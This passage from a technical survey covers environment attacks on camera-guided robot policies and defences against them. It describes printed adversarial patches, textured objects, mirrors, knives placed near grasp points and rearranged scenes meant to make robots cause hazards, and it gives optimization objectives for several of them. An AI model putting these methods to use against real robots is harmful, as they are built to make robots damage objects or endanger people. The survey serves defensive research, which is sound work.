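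The filter treats every occupied square as an obstacle, whether or not anything like it appeared in training. The filter avoided the tubes, so the robot's sensors must have detected them. The learned policy may have missed them because their shape was unfamiliar, or because its laser input is a fairly coarse image, with one pixel per degree.

The filter can't protect the robot from something the robot's sensors don't detect. The laser scanner has trouble with glass, and in one trial the researchers covered a glass door and window with cardboard. The calculation also assumes that the robot moves exactly as commanded, which a walking robot does only approximately. And because the filter works on a flat map, it could block a route that the robot could take, although this did not happen in the tests.

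The safety filter also lengthened the robot's average trip among the modified ladders by 47%. An attacker who only wants to delay the robot might therefore do better against one that uses the filter.

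## Objects and rearranged scenes that mislead camera-guided robots

An object can make a robot fail without blocking its path. A printed pattern can change how the robot's neural network interprets the camera image, so the robot reaches for the wrong thing. Moving an ordinary object can also make a familiar action harmful. For example, a robot that safely lifts a book off a desk every day may break a vase that someone has placed on the book.

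Let $x$ be the camera image of the original scene, $x'$ the image of the altered scene and $\pi$ the robot's policy. The printed pattern changes which action the robot chooses, so $\pi(x') \neq \pi(x)$, but every action still has the same result as before. With the vase, the robot chooses the same action, so $\pi(x') = \pi(x)$, but that action has a different result.

Both are environment attacks, although Xiao and colleagues classify printed patterns as attacks on observations because the patterns work only through the image. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, sorts attacks by the layer of the robot's software they target, such as perception or planning. A misleading pattern belongs under perception, but the vase is harder to place because the robot may identify the book correctly and still not predict what will happen to the vase.

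### Learning from reward and learning from demonstrations

Most newer robot controllers learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. A demonstration is a recording of the robot doing a task correctly, usually while a person steers it. In the simplest version, training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimize

$$\sum_t \lVert \pi_\theta(o_t, l) - a_t \rVert^2$$

where $o_t$ is a recorded image, $l$ the instruction and $a_t$ the action in the recording.

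A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the main steps in the development of these models. RT-2 is a model first trained on images and text, then trained further on a mix of robot recordings and web data so that general knowledge could help control a robot. OpenVLA is an open-source version of the same idea, and π0 added a component that produces smooth, continuous movements. The closely related *world action models* also predict how the scene will change.

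Only two of the systems attacked in this section, a toy robot from 2022 and a robot gripper from 2026, were trained with reinforcement learning. The others were trained mainly on demonstrations, except for a general-purpose GPT-6 model that controls a robot by calling software tools.

An attack that calculates how a pattern changes the network's output can work on both reinforcement learning agents and robots trained to copy demonstrations, since both use networks that turn images into actions. Attacks that rely on a critic's value estimates usually can't, because a network that only copies demonstrations doesn't need to estimate value. Failure rates measured on one kind of system may also not apply to the other. A reinforcement learning agent that loses reward whenever something falls might learn to check what is standing on a book, provided its training includes such scenes. A robot that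 copies demonstrations can learn this only if the demonstrations show it.

### A printed patch against a toy robot

In the version of their paper presented at the AAMAS conference in 2022, Xiao and colleagues describe what was, to their knowledge, the first attack on a physical robot controlled by deep reinforcement learning. They attacked an Anki Vector, a small toy robot with a camera, in a closed playground. A deep Q-network chose whether the robot drove forward, turned left or turned right. In training, the network earned 3 points for each forward move and lost 10 for each collision.

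The attack picks the action $a'$ that the network rates worst for an image $I$ and searches for a pattern $I'$ that makes the network choose it:

$$I' = \arg\min_{I'} \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{CE}\big(\pi(u(I'; I, K_i, T_j)),\, a'\big)$$

Each mask $K_i$ shows only one rectangle of the pattern, and each $T_j$ is a random change in contrast, brightness or rotation. The function $u$ pastes the rectangle into the original image and applies the change. The cross-entropy, CE, is low when the network gives $a'$ a high probability. Summing it over many masks and changes favours a pattern that still works if the printer's colours are slightly off or the patch hangs crooked.

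The researchers printed the pattern, mounted a piece of it in five positions and tested each from 50 viewing angles. With the patch directly in front of the robot, the attack succeeded 55% of the time when the attacker had full access to the network, including its parameters, and 50% of the time when the attacker could only query it. In the other positions, the rates were 33–48% with full access and 29–38% with queries alone. Full access therefore raised the success rate by only 4 to 10 percentage points.

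The experiment had no blank or randomly coloured patch for comparison. An unfamiliar sheet of paper might cause some wrong moves whatever is printed on it.

### Why a flat pattern fails when the camera moves

Many robot arms carry their camera on the wrist, so the view changes with every movement. A flat square seen at an angle $\phi$ from straight on appears to have only $\cos\phi$ of its full area, which is half at 60 degrees and 17% at 80 degrees. A solid object keeps more of its visible area because other sides come into view. For a cube seen from above and to one side, the visible area is $(\cos\phi + \sin\phi)$ times the area of one face, which never falls below one full face.

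In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared a flat patch with a patterned object in simulation. The robot had to reach a soup can, and the attack was meant to draw it to the patch or object instead. The researchers optimized both in the same way and used only starting positions from which the robot could normally reach the can.

| Viewing angle | Drawn to flat patch | Drawn to 3D object | Missed the can, flat patch | Missed the can, 3D object |
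|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 79.0% |
| 20–30° | 54.8% | 62.0% | 66.8% | 77.0% |
| 40–50° | 31.0% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 70.0% |
| 60–70° | 15.0% | 40.0% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| 70–90° | 10.6% | 34.2% | 44.2% | 56.6% |
| Average of all eight ranges | 39.9% | 57.9% | 60.6% | 69.2% |

The flat patch loses most of its ability to attract the robot at steep angles, but the robot still misses the can in 44% of those runs. Using a three-dimensional object instead helps an attacker modestly if the goal is any failure, and much more if the goal is to send the robot to a particular object.

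### Optimizing a texture over many viewpoints

The victim was a simulated gripper with a wrist camera. It had learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The attacker could read the network and change the colours of a mustard bottle, but not its shape. The method repeats four steps:

1. Place the gripper at some distance and angle from the bottle and let the policy act for ten steps.
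2. Draw the bottle with a renderer that can calculate how each pixel depends on the texture, and paste it into the simulator's image.
3. Score the resulting action, and calculate how each part of the texture affected the score.
4. Average over the viewpoints and adjust the texture slightly.

For a texture $T$ and viewpoints with distance $r$ and angles $\theta$ and $\phi$, the aim is

$$T^* = \arg\min_T\; \mathbb{E}_{(r,\theta,\phi)}\big[L(T,r,\theta,\phi)\big]$$

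The main part of the loss $L$ is $1 - \cos\beta + 0.1\,d$, where $\beta$ is the angle between the gripper's heading and the direction of the bottle, and $d$ is the distance between the gripper and the bottle after the action. A second, smaller term favours textures that shift the network's attention from the can to the bottle.

The full method draws the robot towards the bottle, which keeps the bottle in view, and it made the robot fail in 82% of runs. When Lee's group optimized the texture only to disturb the robot's normal actions, the robot recovered as soon as the bottle left the picture and failed in 15% of runs. The weaker version also serves as a rough control, suggesting that a strangely coloured bottle does little harm by itself.

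The order of viewpoints also affected the failure rate. The camera picks up only large areas of colour from far away, and fine detail up close. Starting with distant views and moving closer gave the 82% failure rate. Using all distances at once gave 75%, and starting close gave 69% because the later, coarser changes blurred the detail.

The texture also worked against networks the attacker had not examined. The failure rate was 81% for the original network and 70–78% for three others with different architectures. All four networks did the same task, which may have helped.

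For the physical tests, the researchers made a patterned cube and a patterned cylinder and placed them near a Fetch robot in two settings with different goal objects. The robot failed this often:

| Test | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| Cylinder | 76.7% | 63.3% |
| Object moved during the task | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| 40–70% of the object hidden | 56.7% | 50.0% |

Each figure in the first two rows is based on 30 trials. In simulation, the same objects caused failure in 81–85% of runs. The attack evidently still works after printing, under real lighting and with partial covering, but the physical tests didn't include a plain cube or cylinder, so it is unclear how much of the failure is due to the pattern. Making a texture takes about five hours on one graphics card.

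*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to VLAs, but puts the texture on the object the robot has to handle. It gives more weight to moments when the camera image changes quickly, such as the start of a grasp. The highest failure rate was 96.7%. Ordinary colour changes and random noise on the object did much less harm, so the models tolerate some variation in appearance.

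### One printed square against five policies

A texture has to fit a particular object. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, avoid this by printing a pattern on a 25-centimetre square and laying it under an object the robot is supposed to move. The camera's view of the square still changes, so they simulate how it looks from a fixed camera and the wrist camera, including when other objects cover parts of it.

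They optimized the pattern on a single world action model, FastWAM. Let $H_c$ be the network's internal numbers just before it produces an action in the clean scene, and $H_p$ the same numbers with the patch in view. One version of the attack maximizes

$$D = 1 - \cos(H_p, H_c)$$

where the cosine measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The attacker doesn't have to specify any wrong movement, so the same pattern can serve for tasks that require different movements. The researchers then used it unchanged against four other policies, two world action models and two VLAs. These are the task success rates in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks:

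| Policy | No patch | Random pattern under the object | Optimized pattern under the object | Optimized pattern elsewhere on the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% | 73.3% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% | 81.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% | 74.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% | 50.5% |

The last column shows the result for the most harmful of three other positions. A random pattern in the right place did more damage than the optimized pattern in the wrong place against FastWAM, but less against the other four policies.

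The random pattern accounts for about half of the loss for FastWAM and between 11% and 25% for the others. In Wang and Liu's cooking game, random changes caused at least 83% of the loss. Optimization therefore matters much more here than in the game, and its benefit carries over to policies the attacker never examined. But all five policies perform the same benchmark tasks and may have learned from similar demonstrations. A factory robot might have less in common with the attacker's substitute policy.

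The attacker can also choose which step of a task fails. In six tasks with two objects to move, the researchers shifted the patch from under the first object to under the second. The robots completed only 7 of 300 attempts, but in 90% of the failures they still moved the first object correctly. For π0 this figure was 69%, so the patch sometimes interfered with the first object as well. A patch that took effect slowly would produce a similar result, because the robots usually handle the first object first. Ruling this out would also require knowing how often the robots moved the second object correctly when the patch was under the first.

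Both versions of the printed pattern also disrupted a physical robot's tasks.

### Mirrors and plain panels

Some objects mislead robots without being optimized to do so. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, placed ordinary mirrors at the edge of a simulated work area. They tested five policies that completed 61–73% of their tasks without mirrors. Each policy's success rate, averaged over three mirror arrangements, fell by 10.8 to 56.7 percentage points.

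A mirror is also a physical panel that the robot can bump into. For two of the policies, WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5, the researchers therefore repeated the tests with plain panels of the same size in the same places. They give the number of trials in which only the mirror or only the panel led to failure, and the success rates with plain panels follow from these counts:

| Policy | Panels | No panel | Plain panels | Mirrors |
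|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | One | 67.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| WALL-OSS | Two | 67.5% | 34.2% | 15.0% |
| Awomo-0.5 | One | 60.8% | 23.3% | 15.8% |
| Awomo-0.5 | Two | 60.8% | 39.2% | 6.7% |

With one mirror, most of the loss comes from the panel rather than the reflection. WALL-OSS loses 42 points with the plain panel and only 4 more with the reflection. With two mirrors, the reflections lead to a further loss of 19 points for WALL-OSS and 33 for Awomo-0.5.

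In 50% to 88% of the cases where a robot succeeded with no panel and with a plain panel but failed with a mirror, it had touched neither the plain panel nor the mirror. The percentage varied with the policy and the number of mirrors, and the samples were small (the 88% is 7 out of 8 cases).

A mirrored tabletop is a cleaner test because it adds no obstacle. It reduced the success rate of one policy, Rex-M1 Preview, from 66.7% to 4.2%. Another policy, VPP2, fell from 97.8% to 4.4% on three grasping tasks. In nearly every run, it closed its gripper beside the real object and lifted nothing. On a physical robot arm, the success rate of π0.5, a successor to π0, fell from 77.5% to 52.5% with an upright mirror and to 27.5% with a mirrored tabletop.

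GPT-6 Astra lost the least of any policy, falling from 65.0% to 47.5% on the mirrored tabletop. It touched the upright mirrors more often than any other policy but usually corrected its movements afterwards. An attacker could use a mirror without knowing anything about the robot's software, but how well the mirror works depends heavily on the policy.

### Adding a hazard where the robot will act

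In the attacks so far, the robot fails because it does something different from usual. *RedVLA* adds one object that makes the robot's usual movements dangerous, such as a knife lying on the item it has been told to pick up. The attacker doesn't read the network but does watch the robot work, and puts the object where the gripper usually passes, grasps or shakes. If nothing dangerous happens, the attacker moves it from its position $p_k$ towards the nearest relevant point $x^*$ of the robot's latest path and tries again:

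$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \alpha\,\frac{x^* - p_k}{\lVert x^* - p_k \rVert}$$

With $\alpha$ set to one centimetre, the object moves at most ten centimetres over ten rounds. Across six VLAs, the attack caused the intended hazard in 64.9% to 95.5% of episodes. When the researchers reran the finished scenes on the same models, a single run produced the hazard only 46–71% of the time. As in the maze searches, stopping the search at the first failure makes the result look more reliable than it is. In tests with physical robots, the rate was above 80%.

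More capable models caused hazards more often, because a robot that gives up or misses early in a task never reaches a hazard such as a knife. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of its normal tasks and had the lowest hazard rate. An improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1% and had a hazard rate of 90.5%.

### Rearranging what is already there

*EnvTrap*, which Liu and colleagues published in November 2026, limits the attacker further, to rearranging objects already in the scene. The attack is black-box, and the attacker doesn't watch the victim because they can work out its usual action from the instruction.

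The method starts with a hand-written list of actions and the spatial relations that could make them harmful. It then builds three versions of each scene. The *safe* scene is an ordinary layout. In the desk-clearing task, the *trap* scene has the heavy object on top of the one the robot will remove. The *null-trap* scene has the heavy object beside the one the robot will remove, so the scene looks just as unusual but the action is harmless. No object moves more than half a metre, and the target stays visible.

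Each set of scenes has to pass three checks. The trap must stay stable for 30 seconds if nobody touches it. The same sequence of actions must cause harm in the trap scene but complete the task safely in the other two. Five volunteers must all find the arrangements plausible. This process produced 143 templates in seven hazard families.

The researchers tested four VLAs, an older imitation-trained policy called ACT, and two world models:

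| Model | Success in safe scenes | Hazards in trap scenes | Hazards in null-trap scenes | Safe in one scene, hazard in its pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.4% | 80.0% | 1.4% | 62.9% |
| π0 | 95.7% | 92.9% | 0.0% | 87.1% |
| RT-2 | 84.3% | 81.4% | 0.7% | 67.1% |
| ACT | 85.7% | 84.3% | 0.7% | 78.6% |
| RDT | 88.6% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 74.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 85.7% | 81.4% | 0.7% | 55.7% |
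| DreamZero | 80.0% | 86.4% | 0.0% | 60.7% |

The null-trap rates show that rearranging a scene does not by itself make the robots clumsy. In 91–95% of the pairs of safe and trap scenes, the robots' first eight actions were identical, so they mostly acted as they would have without the trap. They identified the target object correctly every time.

The last column, which corresponds to the formal definition of a successful attack, is not fully consistent with the others. If Cosmos Policy succeeds in 85.7% of safe scenes and causes a hazard in 81.4% of trap scenes, both must happen in at least 67.1% of pairs, but the published figure is 55.7%. Liu and colleagues measured the rates in separate experiments, so the results must have varied between experiments by at least 11 points in total, and differences of a few points between models mean little.

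Ten volunteers looked at 30 scenes and were 95.7% accurate in judging whether the action would cause harm, so a single image contained enough information to recognize these hazards. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the robots, because the volunteers were asked to look for danger, while the robots were told only to do the task.

Liu and colleagues also tested three of the VLAs on physical robots, with 20 trials for each model, family and type of scene:

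| Family | Example | Hazards in trap scenes | Hazards with safety module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Pulling out a book that supports another object | 75–95% | 5–20% |
| Motion path | Opening a microwave door into an object | 50–100% | 15–25% |
| Grasp speed | Carrying a cup too fast | 70–85% | 15–20% |
| Grasp depth | Gripping a bottle too shallowly | 60–70% | 10–25% |
| Heat | Putting plastic in a hot pan | 80–100% | 10–15% |
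| Unsafe material | Putting plastic in a running microwave | 90–95% | 5–25% |
| Obstacle | Reaching through an object in front of the target | 90–95% | 35–50% |

The robots caused a hazard in 82.4% of trap scenes and 1.2% of null-trap scenes. They completed only 59.0% of tasks in the safe scenes, so many of the hazards must have occurred in tasks that these robots could not do reliably. For example, pulling out the book is enough to bring down whatever is on it, even if the robot then drops the book. The paper's definition of a successful attack requires the robot to complete the task in the safe scene, so the attack could have worked on at most about 59% of pairs.

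Some families fit the rearrangement rule poorly. Whether a cup slips depends largely on how fast the robot carries it, and plastic melts in a hot pan wherever the pan is. The support and motion-path families clearly involve rearrangement, and their average rates, 83% and 77%, are close to the overall figure.

### A module that predicts consequences

The safety module in *EnvTrap* is a separate model that checks each proposed action. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that processes images and text, on scene images that were each paired with an action, a label (safe or hazardous) and a description of what would happen. While the robot works, the module receives the current image and the next action. If it predicts harm, it blocks the action and the robot has to plan again.

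In simulation, the module reduced the average hazard rate of the five action policies from 83.4% to 7.2%. The rates were nearly as low on templates not used in its training. On the physical robots, the hazard rate fell from 82.4% to 19.5%.

Much of this benefit is available without special training. In simulation, prompting a model to reason step by step about the action cut hazards by 47 points, and comparing the predicted outcomes of several actions cut them by 60 points, within a similar time limit. Training on trap scenes also reduced false alarms. In safe scenes, robots succeeded 82% of the time with the trained model, compared with 67% with an untrained version given a safety prompt.

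Each of the module's checks takes 158 to 171 milliseconds, and the robot has to wait for the result before doing anything irreversible. The module also lowered average success in simulated safe scenes from 87.1% to 82.0%, with π0 falling the most, from 95.7% to 86.4%. On the physical robots, average success hardly changed, though RDT's fell from 55.7% to 50.0%.

To test the module on unfamiliar hazards, the researchers had GPT-5 propose new ones without seeing *EnvTrap*'s list. They kept two, an object that falls when a drawer opens and a door that swings into an object. The module reduced hazards from 101 to 29 in 120 trials, while success in safe scenes fell from 63.3% to 55.8%. The door hazard closely resembles the motion-path family in the training data, so only the drawer hazard strongly tests the module on a new kind of hazard.

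A robot can have a lower hazard rate without finishing its job. The paper measures success with the module only in safe scenes, so a robot that stopped in front of every trap would get a perfect score. An attacker could then delay the robot by setting traps that the module recognizes. The researchers also didn't test the module in null-trap scenes, where it might block harmless actions because the arrangement looks suspicious.

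*RedVLA* includes a different guard, which monitors the VLA's internal numbers and stops the robot when they resemble those from earlier accidents. On tasks it was trained on, the guard reduced hazards from 90.9% to 31.4%, and on two new tasks from 98.3% to 46.7%. This guard needs access to the robot's neural network, whereas *EnvTrap*'s module needs only the image and the proposed action.

### Knowledge, visibility and type of failure

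| Attack | Victim's training | What the attacker needs | What a person would see | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch, Xiao and colleagues | Reinforcement | The network or queries to it | A patterned sheet | Wrong move, such as a collision |
| 3D object, Lee and colleagues | Reinforcement | The network or a similar one | An oddly coloured object | Robot goes to the wrong object |
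| Textured target, Chen and colleagues | Demonstrations | The network | An oddly coloured object | Task fails |
| Printed square, Liu and colleagues | Demonstrations | A substitute network and the position of the target | A patterned square under an object | Chosen step of the task fails |
| Mirror, Liu and colleagues | Mostly demonstrations | Nothing about the network | An ordinary mirror | Robot grasps in the wrong place |
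| Added hazard, Zhang and colleagues | Demonstrations | Repeated trials with the robot | One extra object, such as a knife | Robot causes harm |
| Rearrangement, Liu and colleagues | Demonstrations | The scene and the instruction | Familiar objects in new places | Robot does its usual action and causes harm |

The success rates for these rows aren't comparable because the studies define failure differently. For example, π0 completed 26% of its tasks with the printed square on the table and caused a hazard in 92.9% of *EnvTrap*'s trap scenes. The first figure doesn't measure harm.

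The table shows that an attacker without access to any network still has several options, such as a mirror or a vase on a book, and keeping the network secret does not protect against these.

A person in the room could remove a strange pattern without knowing how it works. A rearranged desk is harder to deal with because every object on it belongs there, so a person would recognize the danger only if they knew what the robot was about to do.

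## Training agents to withstand altered environments, and detecting the alterations

An agent trained on only one map has had no practice with walls added to that map. One remedy is to train it on altered maps as well, but training cannot cover every possible alteration. The defences in this section differ mainly in how they choose the alterations. One uses a single wall, while others use mazes or obstacles that a second program designs during training.

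### Retraining on one wall

Chen and colleagues tried the cheapest version in 2018. They used CDG, their method for drawing walls across the agent's usual route, and kept the walls that made the agent fail or arrive late. They picked one of these at random, retrained the agent with that wall in place, and then tested it against the others. They call the result "1:N" immunity, because training on one wall is meant to protect against N others. *Immune precision* is the share of previously successful walls that no longer work:

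$$\text{immune precision} = \frac{\text{walls that no longer work after retraining}}{\text{walls that worked before retraining}}$$

They compared this with training on many altered maps and with gradient regularization, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input.

| Method | Immune precision | Training time, 10 × 10 | Training time, 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on one wall | 95.50% | 256.13 s | 1,455.75 s |
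| Training on many altered maps | 96.54% | 984.30 s | 32,259.42 s |
| Gradient regularization | 83.67% | – | – |

One wall gives almost as much protection as many. On the largest maps it takes 24 minutes instead of nine hours.

Some of the published figures conflict. Chen and colleagues give 93.89% as the lowest immune precision for any map size, but their table lists 93.02% for 70 × 70 maps. The ten figures in that table also average 95.33%, not the published 95.50%.

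The 93.02% figure is probably not a misprint. It equals 120 walls out of 129, and the generation precision for this map size implies 129 successful walls on a single map. The results for 30 × 30, 50 × 50 and 60 × 60 maps also fit single-map counts. On 20 × 20 maps, Chen and colleagues found only one wall that still worked after retraining, and the published 97.22% equals 35 walls out of 36. Several of these percentages may therefore come from one map each, like the generation figures.

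### A new route or a new skill

The agent may have learned to go round walls, or it may only have changed its route. The test can't tell these apart.

On the three-by-three grid, the agent goes right, right, up, up, and a wall on any of the four borders it crosses will stop it. Suppose we retrain it with a wall below the goal, and it learns to go up, up, right, right. None of the original four walls blocks its new route, so immune precision is 100%. But a wall on any of the four borders it now crosses will still stop it.

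Chen and colleagues' walls all cross one band of the map, so an agent that learned a route outside the band would avoid most of them. Most of the walls that still worked after retraining stood where the original obstacles were dense. This fits with the agent having changed its route, since the old and new routes may have to pass through the same gap there. A wall in such a gap might also block every route to the goal.

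An attacker could run CDG again using the retrained agent's value estimates. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, and they didn't test the retrained agent on other maps or report how well it does on the original map without a wall. Their results therefore show protection only against a fixed list of walls on one map, placed by an attacker who doesn't respond to the defence.

A defender could respond by retraining the agent on a wall from each new band. Nobody knows how many rounds this would take, or whether the agent would forget how to handle earlier walls. On a 100 × 100 map, 22 rounds would take about as long as training on many altered maps.

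### Recognizing maps that change the route

Another approach is to leave the agent as it is and look for harmful changes to the map. Wang and colleagues built the program that sorted altered maps into the four classes described earlier, according to their effect on the route of a value iteration network (VIN). It takes the VIN's routes on the original and altered maps and works in three steps:

1. If the routes end in different cells, it labels the altered route "unreached".
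2. If the routes are identical, it labels the altered route "unchanged".
3. Otherwise, it draws both routes in different colours on a blank 28 × 28 picture. An image classifier then decides whether the altered route is a small detour or a "fork", meaning a clearly different way.

The first two steps settle 3,720 of the 5,000 pairs of maps, which leaves 1,280 for the classifier. Wang and colleagues added flipped and rotated pictures of forks to the training data so that both classes were equally common, and compared three classifiers:

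| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97% |
| Convolutional neural network | 76% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) | 68% |

Since 84% of these pictures show detours, a program that always answered "detour" would be right about 84% of the time. Both neural networks did worse than that. The support vector machine, an older method that needs less training data, did much better.

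The program sorts 100 pairs of routes in 0.22 seconds, compared with about five minutes by eye. This doesn't include the time the VIN needs to plan the routes.

The program is a good tool for measuring attacks, but a robot couldn't use it as an alarm in an unfamiliar building, because it needs the original map. A defender who has that map can find an added obstacle by comparing the original and current maps cell by cell, without planning any route. The program also shows whether the obstacle matters. A warehouse operator could use it to ignore the many harmless changes and inspect only those that reroute or stop the robot, as long as the operator's current map already shows the new obstacle.

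### Why a hostile maze builder is a poor teacher

Retraining an agent with one added wall prepares it only for that map. To prepare it for many maps, a developer can have a second program build new mazes throughout training. But if that program is rewarded only when the agent fails, it learns to seal off the goal, as described earlier. The agent then gets no reward whatever it does, so it learns nothing.

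Dennis and colleagues reward the builder for regret instead. Their method, PAIRED, trains three programs together:

1. The builder places the starting position, the goal and then the blocks, one at a time.
2. The main agent (the "protagonist") and a second agent (the "antagonist") each attempt the maze several times.
3. The method estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
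4. The builder and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

The following example uses a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.9:

| Maze | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Hostile builder's reward | PAIRED builder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal sealed off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both arrive in 4 moves | 0.729 | 0.729 | −0.729 | 0 |
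| Only the antagonist arrives, in 4 moves | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |
| Only the antagonist arrives, in 10 moves | 0.387 | 0 | 0 | 0.387 |

The hostile builder gets the same reward whenever the protagonist fails, and sealing off the goal is the surest way to make it fail. The PAIRED builder gets the highest reward for the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve, so the mazes become harder as the protagonist improves.

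If training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\;\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the layout of the maze. Dennis and colleagues prove that such a policy solves every solvable maze, provided that some policy can do so and that the gap in return between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the gap between any two successes.

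Heavy discounting can break this condition. With a discount factor of 0.9, success is worth 0.729 in four moves and 0.047 in 30 moves. The two successes differ by 0.682, but the slower one is worth only 0.047 more than failure. With a discount factor of 0.999 and a limit of 250 moves, the condition holds.

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on hand-designed mazes the agents had never seen. PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and one called Maze in 18%. Agents trained with a hostile builder solved Labyrinth in 10% of trials and never solved Maze, and those trained on random mazes solved neither.

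### Keeping the hardest random mazes

Jiang and colleagues found that a builder may not need to learn. In *prioritized level replay*, a simple program generates random mazes, and the method saves those where it estimates the agent's regret is highest. The agent trains on a mixture of saved and new mazes. In the robust version, the agent learns only from saved mazes and attempts new ones only so that the method can estimate its regret.

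The method discards the experience from new mazes because learning from it favours policies that do well on typical mazes at the expense of the worst case. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share $p$ of training uses the saved mazes. Jiang and colleagues guarantee that, at equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret is within $2(1-p)$ of the best achievable. With $p = 0.5$, this margin is 1, which guarantees nothing. If the agent learns only from saved mazes, the margin is zero.

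They also combined replay with PAIRED. The table shows average returns on unseen mazes, after training with at most 25 blocks per maze:

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze | Sixteen Rooms | Average of eight test mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile builder | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| PAIRED | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Random mazes | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| PAIRED with replay | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
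| Ordinary replay | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Robust replay | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Robust replay, trained twice as long | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Training on random mazes worked better than PAIRED here, the opposite of the earlier result. Jiang and colleagues point out that Dennis and colleagues limited random mazes to 25 blocks but let PAIRED use 50. When both methods could use 50 blocks, random mazes again did better. At that limit, agents trained on random mazes or with any of the replay methods eventually solved almost every test maze. Part of PAIRED's original advantage may have come from denser mazes rather than regret. A developer should probably try varied, fairly cluttered random maps before training a builder.

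The robust replay agent solved mazes by roughly following the wall on its right, so a detached wall might trap it. A detached wall might also trap the agents trained with ACCEL.

### Larger mazes and missing guarantees

Replay depends on the random generator producing useful mazes often enough. Mead and colleagues tested this by adding a key and a locked door to the mazes. Only a few random layouts require the agent to fetch the key. Ordinary replay with the usual regret estimates did very badly on test mazes that required it. A better estimate helped considerably in 13 × 13 training mazes, but performance dropped in 17 × 17 and 21 × 21 mazes, where useful layouts are harder to find.

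Their alternative builds each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it. If the agent runs into trouble, the builder can link its reward to the part it just added, whereas a builder that plans the whole maze in advance gets a single score for it. This method clearly beat replay in the larger mazes, but in ordinary 13 × 13 mazes its final results were similar to those of the best replay methods. It also took about four times as long to train.

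The guarantees for both PAIRED and replay apply only if training reaches an equilibrium, which it may never do. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) addresses this by replacing the builder with a list of mazes and a probability $y_i$ for each. The agent and the adversary then play

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{y}\;\sum_i y_i\, s(\pi,\theta_i) + \alpha H(y)$$

where $s$ is the agent's regret in maze $\theta_i$. The entropy $H(y)$ is highest when all the probabilities are equal, so this term stops the adversary from choosing the same maze every time. The adversary also learns much faster than the agent. Under these and some technical conditions, training provably approaches a point where small adjustments no longer help either side. Such a point can still be far from the best policy overall.

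The method outperformed earlier ones in two of three test environments, but the tested version departs from the conditions of the proof. It also replaces regret with *learnability*. For a task that the agent solves with probability $p$, this is

$$p(1-p)$$

Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent solves a maze half the time, and zero when it always or never solves it. This suits training, since an agent learns little from constant failure. But an attacker most wants mazes that always defeat the agent, and this score gives the adversary no reason to choose them.

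*Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies* (2026) extends adaptive training to navigation environments with continuous settings and reports results competitive with those of other adaptive methods.

### Moving the goal instead of adding a wall

An agent can also navigate well but pursue the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was nearly always in the top left corner. The mouse may learn to go to that corner whether or not the cheese is there. An attacker can then make it miss the cheese by moving the cheese elsewhere, without blocking the mouse's way.

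Ordinary training does little to prevent this. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of 1,000, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.1% of the available reward on average. Its regret in that maze, however, can be close to the maximum. A method that searches for high-regret mazes should therefore find such mazes and train on them much more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the smallest possible can't have this weakness in any maze the adversary can choose.

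With random training, the mouse reliably looked for the cheese only when the cheese was away from its usual place in at least about 10% of mazes. With regret-based training, 1% was enough, and for some versions even less. The strongest version made small edits to saved mazes and calculated the best possible return exactly. It worked at every rate tested above zero, down to one maze in 100,000, in this task and two others.

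Exact calculation is rarely possible outside small grids. In a harder task with keys and chests, the same method with estimated returns did worse than random training, because the agent rarely found the best strategy and the regret estimates were too low. Replay also can't help if the revealing mazes never appear. Editing can create them, but only if the developer allows the right kind of edit. For example, a method that only rearranges walls will not teach the mouse that cheese can move.

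### A moving obstacle that gets smarter

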